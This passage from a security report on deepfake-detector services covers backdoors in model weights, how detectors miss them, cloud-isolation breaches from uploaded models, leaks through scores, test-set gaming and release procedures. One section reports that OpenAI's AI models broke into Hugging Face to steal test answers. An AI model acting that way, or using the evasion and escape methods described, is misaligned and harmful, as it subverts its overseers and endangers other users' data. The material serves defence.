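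A later method avoids giving the model the suspicious input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a technique inspired by random self-reducibility, in which the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule *f* with $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. To find $f(x)$, the user picks a random *r*, queries the model on $x+r$ and *r*, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With a suitable choice of *r*, both inputs look random, so a trigger in *x* has no effect. The defence needs only query access and works against undetectable backdoors, but it requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, which deepfake detection lacks.

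### Searching a finished detector

Backdoors built without cryptography may be easier to find. Neural Cleanse, a well-known search method, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class *y*, it looks for a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, which marks the pixels to cover, that together turn clean images into that class:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)x+m\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

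The first term penalises images that aren't classified as *y*, and the second penalises large masks. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, the method reports a backdoor. A deepfake detector has only two classes, so there are too few masks for an outlier to stand out. The operator would have to compare the detector's masks with those of clean detectors of the same type.

Hong and colleagues evaded this search by using a larger trigger. On images of handwritten digits, a chessboard pattern covering 18% of the picture reduced the detection rate to 10% or less, while the backdoor still worked more than 98% of the time. When they used a smaller pattern and weakened the backdoor to a 93% success rate, Neural Cleanse did not detect it.

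Newer methods also compare the network's internal activity. FeatureRE searches the network's representations, rather than the pixels, for a change that separates triggered images from clean ones, and UNICORN searches both. Choudhary and colleagues tested these two methods and Neural Cleanse on a backdoor they had designed, using nine combinations of network and dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the methods' average advantage over guessing was 0.12, which means they would be right 56% of the time if half of the models were backdoored.

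Searches can do much better when the operator has the training data. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose triggers for text classifiers and refine them using the classifier's responses. They then trained the classifier to give correct answers despite these triggers. The average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. The method could suit a spam filter that the operator retrains on users' reports. But it takes its first guesses from the poisoned training set, which an operator who receives only a weight file doesn't have.

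Searches for a single pattern work poorly if the trigger varies from image to image, as in the passcode attack on deepfake detectors. A search would have to reconstruct both the passcode and the network that makes the patterns.

Triggers with several parts are also hard to reconstruct. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted backdoors in language models that activated only if a text contained all *k* chosen strings. He used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then trained a second model on the backdoored model's responses to them. With one or two strings, this took no more examples than training on correct labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

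Even so, Kaneko proves that poisoned labels alone can't give a trigger the protection of a digital signature. If training on labelled examples teaches the attacker's model a rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training to get a model that follows it too. In one experiment, the input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. The attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than chance.

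This result should cover the dirty-label passcode attack, but the defender would need many faces with the right passcode, and the attacker has no reason to supply them. The result doesn't cover edited weights. An attacker who uploads a weight file can write a rule into it that a model couldn't learn from any amount of poisoned data, so in principle, accepting weights exposes an operator to better-hidden backdoors than accepting samples does.

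### Whether retraining removes a backdoor

Many users fine-tune a cloned or uploaded model on their own clean data. This sometimes removes a backdoor, but the results differ between experiments. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after fine-tuning in two of them. The photo classifier was fine-tuned for five passes over clean data.

| Detector and source | Backdoor | Before | After |
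|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos, Hong and colleagues | Poisoned data | 98% | 82% |
| Small photos, Hong and colleagues | Edited weights | 97% | 88% |
| People in camera images, Ring and Divyanshu | Poisoned data | 74% | 36% |
| People in camera images, Ring and Divyanshu | Structure | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows come from HiddenLayer's *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), which reports that fine-tuning more than halved the effect of the poisoned backdoor. Fine-tuning probably removed that backdoor completely, because a detector without any backdoor also erred on 36% of the triggered images. The poisoned backdoor was an easy case, since it was weak from the start and had lowered ordinary accuracy from 77% to 67%. The structural backdoor stayed at 100% because fine-tuning changes weights, not operations. It also survived conversion to ONNX and to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format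 for fast processing.

Hong and colleagues protect their edited weights from fine-tuning on purpose. A typical neuron calculates

$$a=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$$

and training changes *w* only if *a* is above zero for some training image. They lower *b* until clean images no longer activate the neuron. Clean data then leaves its weights alone, and only the trigger still activates it. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the rest, sounds like the right answer to this, but the attackers had avoided such neurons in the convolutional layers that it prunes. Their backdoors still succeeded at least 81% of the time after pruning that cost five points of accuracy.

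Bober-Irizar and colleagues got a very different result with the same kind of attack. When they fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and the structural one remained. The change of task may explain the difference, since it changes more of the network than further training on similar images does. Their hand-edited backdoor was also weaker than the poisoned one in a separate test on small photos. Fine-tuning a deepfake detector on a few more deepfakes is closer to Hong and colleagues' experiment.

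In theory, an attacker can make a backdoor that fine-tuning can't remove. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but can't be changed by ordinary training. The converted network can't learn anything new, so a user would see that fine-tuning had no effect. It also has one more layer than the original, so it wouldn't fit an architecture the operator supplies.

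Training from scratch is more reliable. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones and retrained on clean data, they removed the poisoned and hand-edited backdoors but not the structural one. An operator who also supplies the architecture and the data can therefore remove all three, but the resulting model makes no use of the uploaded weights.

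## How one user's job can reach other users' data and models

A backdoored weight file affects only the people who use a detector that loads it or a copy of it, but an attacker who can run code on a shared service may be able to read or replace other customers' detectors. Cloud engineers call these customers tenants, and tenant isolation means keeping each tenant's jobs away from everyone else's files.

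### What a job can touch

A detector service runs training jobs, which produce weights, and inference jobs, which score inputs. Each job usually runs in a container on a machine in a cluster. A container has its own files but shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, with the other containers on that machine. Hostile code that runs in a job, for example from a weight file, starts with all the access that job has.

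| Within reach | Why an ordinary job needs it | What hostile code may gain |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Memory, disk and graphics processor | Files of other jobs on the same machine |
| The internal network | Fetching data, reporting progress | Databases and queues that trust any request from inside |
| The job's cloud identity | Permission to open the user's dataset | Everything else that the identity may open |
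| The store of datasets and weights | Reading examples, saving the new weights | Other tenants' data and detectors |

A job often gets its cloud identity from a metadata service, which is reachable only from inside the machine. The service returns a temporary access token to any program in the job that requests one, whether that program is the training software or an attacker's code.

### Reading a detector and overwriting it

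An attacker who reads another tenant's files harms that tenant and the people whose pictures or recordings the files contain. If the attacker copies a detector, they can also test fakes on their own computer until one passes, without sending the service suspicious queries. Copying the detector does not change the verdicts it gives other users.

An attacker who can overwrite the detector controls its later verdicts. They could replace it with a backdoored copy that is almost as accurate on clean inputs. Caps on contributions and voting over separate parts of the data don't prevent this, because the attacker changes the finished detector instead of its training data. Tests run before the swap don't cover the replacement. The applicants whose payslips a letting agency checks have no account on the service and can't tell that the weights have changed.

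Cloud services have separate permissions for reading and writing, so an operator can grant one without the other.

### From one uploaded model to a cluster

In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz tested whether a model uploaded to Hugging Face could reach other customers. Its researchers copied the language model GPT-2, added code to run when the service opened the file, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still let users run them. When the researchers sent their model a request, they gained control of its container. A later version answered questions normally but ran a command whenever it received a chosen keyword.

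From the container, Wiz's researchers could query the metadata service of the machine running it. They used the machine's credentials to get an access token for the cluster, listed the containers running there and read stored secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have reached other customers' models. It recommended a setting that limits how many network steps the metadata service's replies can travel, so they reach the machine but not the containers on it.

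The researchers also found a way to overwrite other customers' software. Spaces, Hugging Face's application hosting service, builds a container from a recipe the user supplies. The finished container was well isolated, but the recipe's build commands ran in a different environment, which could reach an internal store of container images. The store also held other customers' images, and the researchers could have replaced any of them. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal stores.

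Hugging Face said it had resolved all issues related to the attack and had more strictly separated the areas where models run. It continued to accept pickle files, although it described the extra protection they require as a burden on its engineers.

### Attacks through the internal network

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a test on Replicate, a service that runs models its users submit as containers. The test container had few privileges, but it shared its network with one of Replicate's own containers, which had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue of many customers' requests and results. The connection was already authenticated, so the researchers could insert their own commands into it without knowing the password.

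The researchers altered a request from a second account they owned, to avoid touching real customers' data. They redirected its results to their server, read both the input and the output, and showed that they could change the output. On a detector service, an attacker with this access could change "fake" to "genuine" for one chosen file. The weights would stay the same, so neither retesting the detector nor comparing its files with a clean copy would reveal the attack.

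Replicate had known it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought the containers' network isolation gave it more time, according to nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. On 2 February 2024, less than a day after consulting Wiz, it removed the network privileges the attack required. By 20 February it was encrypting all internal traffic from model containers. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

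Wiz later reached Replicate's queue by another route, as Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) explain in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors, attaches some files and folders to each container. It checked all the locations before attaching them one by one, so a specially built container could make one attachment change where the next one pointed and gain access to the host machine's files. On Replicate's machine, the researchers found the queue's password. At DigitalOcean, another cloud company, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and those credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit.

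A third Wiz investigation, *SAPwned*, began with an ordinary training job on SAP AI Core, a service for business customers. A network filter blocked most of the job's traffic but exempted traffic sent under the filter's own user ID, and the platform let jobs run under that ID. Once past the filter, the researchers found internal services that required no login. Some held datasets and code from many customers. Another let them start a program with full control of the cluster, and with it they could read customers' keys to outside cloud accounts. They also got write access to SAP's container images.

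SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February 2024, but Wiz bypassed the fix twelve days later. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May. The filter had been the main barrier, and Wiz argued that protecting the services behind it better could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

### Google identities with too many permissions

Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning service, lets customers run their own code in training jobs. Each job needs an identity with access to the customer's project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources and permissions. In November 2024, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* reported that the identity of custom training jobs could create, read, overwrite and delete all the storage in a project, and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Someone with permission only to start training jobs could therefore have replaced any detector stored in the project.

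Unit 42 then deployed a malicious model, as a customer might unknowingly do after downloading one from a public site. This model ran under another identity, which had read-only access, but the researchers could still copy every other model deployed in the project. The copies included the added weights of fine-tuned language models, which Google's interface didn't allow users to export.

Google fixed both flaws. Neither attack crossed from one Google customer to another, since Unit 42 worked in its own test project. But a company that runs a detector service on Vertex AI might keep all its users' detectors in one project. Google would treat that company as a single tenant, so Google's isolation wouldn't separate the company's users from each other.

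In 2026, Unit 42 showed that an AI agent running on Vertex AI could misuse its default identity to compromise a customer's wider cloud environment. Google revised its documentation and, according to Security Point Break (2026), now recommends that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has only the permissions it needs. Customers who don't may still be giving their jobs too much access.

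### Swapping a detector during its upload

An attacker could also have replaced another Google customer's model without access to that customer's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Python software for Vertex AI. The software first copies an uploaded model to temporary storage. If the user didn't choose a storage location, the software built the storage's name from the project's name and region. It checked whether storage with this name existed, but not who owned it.

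Storage names are unique across all of Google Cloud. An attacker who knew a project's name, which is often public, could create the storage first. The victim's software then uploaded the model to the attacker's storage. In Hadad's test, the attacker's program detected the new file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it after 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement about a second later. When the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and obtained credentials that could also read the victim's other deployed models.

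The attack worked only if the victim had never used the default storage in that region. Google added a random string to the name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April.

Hadad's replacement file was a pickle that ran code, but the attacker could instead have sent a detector with a backdoor in its weights. To catch either swap, the service would have to compare the checksum of the file it received with one that the user's computer calculated before the upload.

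### A conversion bot that other users trusted

Hugging Face ran a public service that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, and a bot would convert the model and propose adding the new file. The file was added only if the repository's owner accepted the change. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported in February 2024 that the converter opened these PyTorch files without restrictions, so an attacker could use a malicious model to take control of it.

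The bot's access token was in the same container, which could connect to the internet. HiddenLayer confirmed that it could run code and send a request to an outside server, but it didn't take the token. An attacker with the token could have posed as the bot and proposed a backdoored model to any repository. Owners had good reason to trust the bot's proposals, since it had already made more than 42,000 contributions. Google had accepted one for an image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model.

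HiddenLayer also tested whether code left by one conversion would affect the next. In its own copy of the environment, an altered function was still in place after the page reloaded. An attacker could therefore have changed other users' models during conversion.

The converter had a safety check that rejected the converted file if its size differed from the original's by more than 1%. HiddenLayer's code ran before this check and replaced it with a harmless function. The check on a converted file therefore belongs outside the machine that converted it.

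HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, but its report doesn't describe a fix. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors software, had already listed code execution in the conversion tool among its findings.

### Files that one user stores and another opens

In many teams, one person saves a trained model and a colleague opens it, so an attacker doesn't always have to break out of a job to reach other users' data and models. HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* (2024) examined ClearML, a platform for managing machine learning projects. ClearML stored some objects as pickles, and opening a malicious pickle ran its code on the user's computer. That user may have access to datasets and detectors that the attacker can't reach.

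ClearML's file server also accepted changes from anyone who could connect, without requiring a login. If an attacker altered a file directly, the web page still showed the old size and checksum. ClearML didn't recalculate the checksum, so a user who compared the displayed checksum with the expected one would have seen no difference.

The attacker still had to know the file's path, which contained a long random identifier. HiddenLayer got around this with a malicious web page that made a logged-in user's browser invite the attacker to the team's workspace. ClearML worked with HiddenLayer to resolve the flaws before publication. According to Safety, a database of software flaws, version 1.14.3 added a hash check for pickle files. The check can reveal that someone has replaced a file, but it doesn't show that the original upload was harmless.

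### Real attacks in 2026

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face by a route similar to one Wiz had found there two years earlier. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed datasets. The intruder took control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. *Rogue AI models exploited zero-day flaw to hack Hugging Face, OpenAI reveals* (Selane, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the intruder was its own AI models, which were trying to steal the answers to a test.

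Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or applications, and it checked its container images and software packages and found them clean. Banning dangerous weight files isn't enough to prevent such an intrusion, because the attacker's code arrived in a dataset.

Some attacks can steal secrets from a service without running any code on it. In August, Arghire (2026) reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MLflow, a program for tracking training runs and storing models. They made the MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and return secrets, including cloud credentials. A detector service that downloads datasets from user-supplied web addresses could have the same weakness.

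### Isolation and what it costs

Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise against relying on containers alone and recommend virtual machines or gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that breaks out of its container still has to escape the virtual machine. If the operator deletes the virtual machine after each job, altered functions like those HiddenLayer left behind can't affect the next user.

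This adds little to the cost of training. Ultralytics quoted $1.89 an hour for a graphics processor, so the two minutes spent starting and deleting a machine add about six cents to a job that costs several dollars. But a visitor who wants to check one picture won't wait two minutes, so the operator would have to keep a machine running for each detector, at about $1,360 a month. For the 17 detectors DeepFake-O-Meter had in 2024, that would be about $23,000 a month. Smaller detectors may run well enough on ordinary processors, which are cheaper.

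A block on outgoing network access has to cover the metadata service and other internal addresses. The block also stops honest users' training code from downloading packages or starting weights while it runs, so the operator has to supply these in advance and keep them up to date.

The safest job has no cloud credentials. A separate program can copy the user's dataset into the virtual machine before training and collect the weights afterwards. If a job must connect to storage itself, its identity should be able to read only that dataset and should expire when the job ends. Operators have to set up these permissions for each kind of job, and a missing permission makes a legitimate job fail. This may be one reason cloud companies give default identities such broad access.

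Training jobs also shouldn't be able to write to the store from which the service loads its detectors. A job can save its result in a separate folder. A program that never runs users' code then copies approved weights into the main store and records their checksum where no job can change it. The machine that loads the detector checks the weights against that checksum each time. This means users can no longer replace a running detector in one step, but it also stops an attacker who has taken over a training job from doing so.

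Uploaded archives also need limits. ZIP compression can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 1 GB upload could expand to roughly a terabyte and fill the shared disk. The operator should count the bytes while unpacking, because the size stated in the archive may be false. The program must also reject file paths that lead outside the job's folder. HiddenLayer found a related flaw in ClearML that let a malicious dataset write a file anywhere on the computer of a user who downloaded it.

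When a server downloads a file for a user, it should look up the link's IP address, reject it if it is internal, and connect only to the address it checked. It has to repeat this after every redirect, or an attacker could use a public link that redirects to the metadata service. It should also refuse links to files on its own disk. Because internal addresses are blocked, users whose data is on a private company server will have to upload it themselves.

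### Detectors submitted as containers

A submitted container is a program, so the operator can't convert it to safetensors or restrict which functions it calls without breaking it. Since scanners can miss new malware, the operator has to rely on isolation to limit what the container can reach. If contributors send build instructions instead of a finished image, the operator has to isolate the build step too, as the Spaces case showed.

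Isolation from the network doesn't fully protect visitors' files, because the container still has to return a score. A malicious detector could keep a visitor's picture in memory and later send it to its maker in the digits of the scores for specially marked test images. If the picture takes up *B* bits and the service allows *k* different scores, the attacker needs about

$$n=\frac{B}{\log_2 k}$$

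queries to retrieve it. A small thumbnail of 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, would take about 800 queries if scores have six decimal places. With DeepFake-O-Meter's limit of 30 submissions a day, one account could do this in 27 days. Rounding scores to two decimal places raises the number to about 2,400 queries, or 80 days, but an attacker with more accounts could still be faster.

Restarting the container from a clean copy after each visitor's file closes this route, if the container can't save anything elsewhere. Reloading the weights each time makes every check slower. A compromise is to accept containers only from known research groups and restart them less often.

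Isolation doesn't make the detector's verdicts trustworthy either. The signature backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues described is hard to fit into a weight file, but a programmer could add it to a container in a few lines of ordinary code. The container would work normally in its virtual machine, without any outside communication, and accept any fake the programmer had signed.

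## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a retrained detector

Isolation can keep a detector away from other users' files, but it doesn't protect the people who rely on the detector's verdicts. To protect them, the operator has to run a release test, which is the set of checks a retrained detector must pass before its new weights replace the ones in use.

Roboflow's upload instructions describe no check between attaching weights to a dataset version and using them for predictions. They also include a command for uploading weights under a separate name, without tying them to a dataset version, so a team can try a candidate that way first.

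### What to test

The operator needs test files of known origin that no contributor can see, change or add to. A contributor who uploads weights may have trained them on the same public collections the operator uses for testing. Files recorded after the upload avoid this problem because they can't have been in the training data. The operator should set the new threshold on separate files, since tuning it on the test files makes the detector look better than it is.

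The operator then runs the old and new versions on the same files and compares the results separately for each kind of input, such as each generator, file format or skin tone. An average would have hidden the large gap between skin tones that Das and colleagues found after repeated retraining. But comparing many kinds of input can produce apparent differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed. When one kind of input looks worse, the operator can collect new files of that kind and test again.

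It also helps to count the files that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the test includes 10,000 fakes:

| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 8,500 | 500 |
| Old version missed | 600 | 400 |

The new version catches 91% of fakes, up from 90%, but it misses 500 fakes that the old one caught. If most of those come from one older generator, anyone who still uses it can now get fakes through. Someone should look at these 500 files before approving the release.

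For some files, a single new error should block the release. For example, a release test that included the real TikTok app would have caught the attack in which Lan and colleagues used clones of the app. An antivirus company can test every version of its detector on the most widely used programs, but an attacker can still target a small competitor whose program isn't tested.

### How many files the test needs

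Suppose the old version wrongly flags 1% of genuine inputs and the new one flags 1.5%. The operator wants an 80% chance of noticing this (the test's power), and a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. If each version gets its own independent sample of genuine inputs, the number needed per version is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ = 0.01 and $p_2$ = 0.015 are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. This gives about 7,700, or 15,400 files in total.

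If both versions score the same files, only their disagreements matter. Let *b* be the share of genuine files that only the new version flags, and *c* the share that only the old one flags. Then

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

The difference *b* − *c* is still half a percentage point, but the more false alarms the two versions share, the fewer files the test needs.

| False alarms of the old version that the new one repeats | Only new flags (*b*) | Only old flags (*c*) | Genuine files needed |
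|---|---|---|---|
| About as many as chance predicts | 1.49% | 0.99% | 7,700 |
| Half | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| All | 0.5% | 0% | 1,600 |

A fine-tuned detector will probably repeat many of its parent's mistakes, so one of the lower numbers is more likely to apply. But all of the numbers assume that the files are independent. If the operator takes ten frames from each video and a detector always classifies all ten the same way, 7,700 frames provide only as much information as 770 independent files.

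Tests that are too small let worse detectors through. With 1,000 separate genuine files per version, the operator would detect a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5% only about one time in six. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to approve a release. A stricter rule is to approve only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase is below half a percentage point. If both versions have a false positive rate of 1%, testing each on about 6,200 separate genuine files gives an 80% chance of passing.

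### A trial on real traffic

Even a large test set may not resemble the files users currently send. The operator can run the new weights on incoming files for a while but keep giving users the old version's verdicts. Reviewers then need to examine only the files on which the two versions disagree. If a service receives 20,000 files a day and the versions disagree on 1% of them, reviewers would have 200 files to review each day.

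Suppose 90 of the reviewed files are genuine, and the new version flagged 60 of them while the old one flagged 30. If both versions had the same false positive rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The method works only if reviewers can find out which files are genuine.

Next, the operator can give the new verdicts to a small share of users, perhaps 5%, and increase that share in steps. Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single files, because someone who submits a file twice then doesn't get two different answers. The software should switch back to the old weights automatically if the share of flagged files leaves a preset range. Complaints take longer to arrive, especially if people don't know that a detector rejected their files, so each step may need to last weeks.

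Small services learn little from a partial release. DeepFake-O-Meter received about 78 submissions a day in early 2024, so a release to 5% of them would test the retrained detector on about four a day. A service of that size has to rely mainly on its test set and on running both versions side by side for longer.

Finally, a named person who neither trained the detector nor contributed to it should approve the release. They need to see the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, the changes to the training data, and the overall score. Their approval should include the weight file's hash, so that nobody can swap in another file unnoticed. An urgent fix may justify a shorter trial if the old version is ready to run again.

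### Why a backdoored detector passes

If a share *q* of the test files carries the trigger, the detector's measured error rate is

$$e=(1-q)\,e_{clean}+q\,e_{trigger}$$

An operator who doesn't know the trigger has no test files that contain it, so *q* is zero and the error rate on triggered files has no effect on the test result. A larger test set makes the estimate of $e_{clean}$ more precise but doesn't help find the backdoor. Many backdoors slightly reduce accuracy on clean files, but this loss can look like an ordinary side effect of retraining.

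The operator can add known triggers, such as chessboards and white patches, to some test files. This catches careless attackers and people who copy a published attack unchanged. It won't catch a secret pattern, let alone a cryptographic backdoor like those of Goldwasser and colleagues.

But attackers eventually have to use the trigger. If the operator keeps the old version running in the background after the release, the new version may label a triggered fake "genuine" while the old one labels it "fake". Reviewers would then see the file among the 200 disagreements they receive each day, instead of it going unnoticed among 20,000 files. Running both versions roughly doubles the computation, and it works only if the old version lacks the backdoor and would have caught the fake.

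### How repeated submissions wear out a test set

A hidden test set loses value each time someone learns a score on it. Suppose 100 candidate detectors all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the operator tests them on the same 1,000 files. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}}\approx0.95\text{ percentage points}$$

If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 92.4% on average, by luck. An operator who publishes that score overstates the detector's accuracy by more than two points.

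A contributor can also exploit the scores deliberately. They submit a detector that gives each file a random but repeatable verdict. It will be right on about half of the *n* test files. If it scores slightly above 50%, they keep it, and if it scores below, they reverse its verdicts. After *k* submissions, they combine all the detectors by majority vote. The vote is right on a share of the test files of about

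$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 submissions and 1,000 test files, the share is 79%, although the contributor has never seen a test file and the combined detector is no better than a coin toss on anything else. This is easiest with containers, which can hold any program. But an honest team that keeps whichever changes raise the score will also fit its detector to the test set, only more slowly.

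Telling contributors only whether they passed reveals far less, because every random detector fails. The operator can also limit the number of scored submissions, replace some of the files every month, and reserve a second test set for final candidates. If detectors do clearly better on the old files than on new ones of the same kind, the old set may no longer be a reliable test. BitMind's competition reduces this problem by scoring detectors on both fresh media and fixed sets.

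### Records that make withdrawal possible

Suppose an operator learns in August that an account has been sending poisoned samples since March. They have to find every detector trained on those samples, as well as any detectors that other people fine-tuned from those. They can do this only if they kept the right records from the start.

| Record | Why a withdrawal needs it |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, with a hash of each sample | To find the training runs that used a bad sample |
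| Contributor and date for each sample, label and weight file | To find everything else the account sent |
| Source of each label | To find labels that a suspect detector proposed |
| Parent model | To find later detectors that started from the bad weights |
| Hash of the weight file, threshold and software versions | To restore exactly the detector that ran before |
| Detector version behind each verdict | To find the people whose results need checking |

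The Ultralytics platform automatically records part of this, namely a run's parent model, the fixed version of the dataset, the training settings and a command for repeating the run. Users can add notes to a model, for example about its release. But anyone with edit access can replace these notes, and they can't exceed 500,000 characters, which is room for fewer than 7,800 of the common 64-character hashes. An operator should therefore keep the full list of samples and contributors in a separate log that allows additions but no changes.

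Deleted models stay in the platform's trash for 30 days. An operator who deletes old versions and discovers the poisoning six weeks later cannot restore them unless they saved copies elsewhere. The operator also has to record who cloned the detector and tell them about the withdrawal.

### What a signature proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard for digitally signing models in any format. The signer's software hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone can later recalculate the hashes and check the signature. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its public catalogue this way.

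Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free signing service that doesn't require them to store a key. As Sigstore's *Security model* explains, the signer's computer creates a key that exists only in memory and gets a short-lived certificate linking the key to the signer's login identity. The computer then signs the file and records the signature in a public log. Someone who takes over the signer's account may be able to sign files in the signer's name.

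According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a successful signature check shows that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that the model hasn't changed since it was signed. Such a check could have exposed the file swap that Hadad demonstrated on Google's Vertex AI, if the service had required the customer's signature before using the file. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures whenever someone uploads a model, selects it for use or trains another model from it. Google adds that the guarantee holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

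A valid signature is no evidence that the weights are harmless. A contributor can sign a backdoored detector as easily as a good one, and the signature will prove only that the file arrived intact. It also doesn't establish what data the signer used. In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025) was still working with another industry group to add training-data sources to the signature format. Even if a signature covers that information, it shows who supplied it but not whether it is true.

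A signature stays valid after the operator withdraws a detector, so an attacker who can write to the operator's store could put back an old, poisoned version and it would still pass the signature check. The machine that loads the detector therefore also needs a current list of approved hashes.

### Going back, retraining or unlearning

Restoring an old version is the fastest remedy, since the operator only has to load a stored file with its old threshold and matching software. But that version must predate the first bad sample, not just the first complaint. In the case of the account that began in March, the newest safe version in August is about five months old and hasn't learned from anything collected since. BitMind's oldest snapshot, for example, was clearly worse than its newest on images from newer generators.

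Retraining without the bad data keeps the useful new samples. The operator has to start from weights that predate the poisoning, because fine-tuning the poisoned detector on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. Retraining a small detector may cost only a few dollars in computing time. If the operator uses a majority vote of detectors, each trained on a separate group of accounts, only the detector whose group included the attacker has to be retrained.

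Retraining removes only the poison that the operator has found. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that unidentified samples remain in the training data and put the trigger back into the new model. Suppose an attacker sent 1,000 poisoned samples and the operator found 700. The other 300 might still be enough, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 with language models. When in doubt, the operator should remove everything from the suspect accounts, including samples that look harmless.

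Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen samples from a trained model without training it again. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without those samples. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which data that is. An operator who suspects poisoning usually knows only some of the samples that need to be removed.

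*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on models trained with flipped labels or a backdoor, assuming that the owner had identified all the poisoned data. Even then, how well the methods worked varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting. One method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels among 50,000 training pictures, but not with 5,000.

Schoepf and Foster designed their method for cases where the operator has found only some of the poisoned data. They report in their abstract that it lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. But even a small loss of accuracy could mean many more false alarms from a detector with a false positive rate near 1%.

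Attackers can also target data removal. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes contributors who submit data designed to make unlearning slow and then ask the operator to delete it. Like flooding a website with requests, this uses up computing time, even if the detector stays accurate.

The evidence favours restoring an old version at once, then retraining from clean weights. Unlearning might be worth trying when retraining would be too expensive, but the operator can't assume it worked. The poisoned samples may reveal the trigger, which the operator didn't know at the first release. If so, the operator can add it to clean test files and check whether it still changes the verdict.

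### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their intended use. Article 15 of the Act covers two of the problems described here (European Commission, *Article 15*).

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that feedback loops, in which a system's output influences its later input, can gradually shift the data a model receives. Letting an earlier detector label new training images can create such a loop. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, its developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. To reduce the risk, an operator could have people label a random sample of incoming files, chosen regardless of the detector's scores.

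The article also covers deliberate manipulation, requiring high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means attacks on pre-trained components used in training, which would include a backdoored weight file that someone uploads as a starting point. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so an operator may have to update this figure after retraining.

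Whether a detector is high-risk depends on who will use it and for what:

| Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Police check whether recordings offered as evidence are deepfakes | Yes |
| A school or university detects forbidden behaviour during tests | Yes |
| Cameras directly protect the perimeter of an electricity site | Yes |
| Police detect weapons or suspicious parcels | Not under the law-enforcement category |
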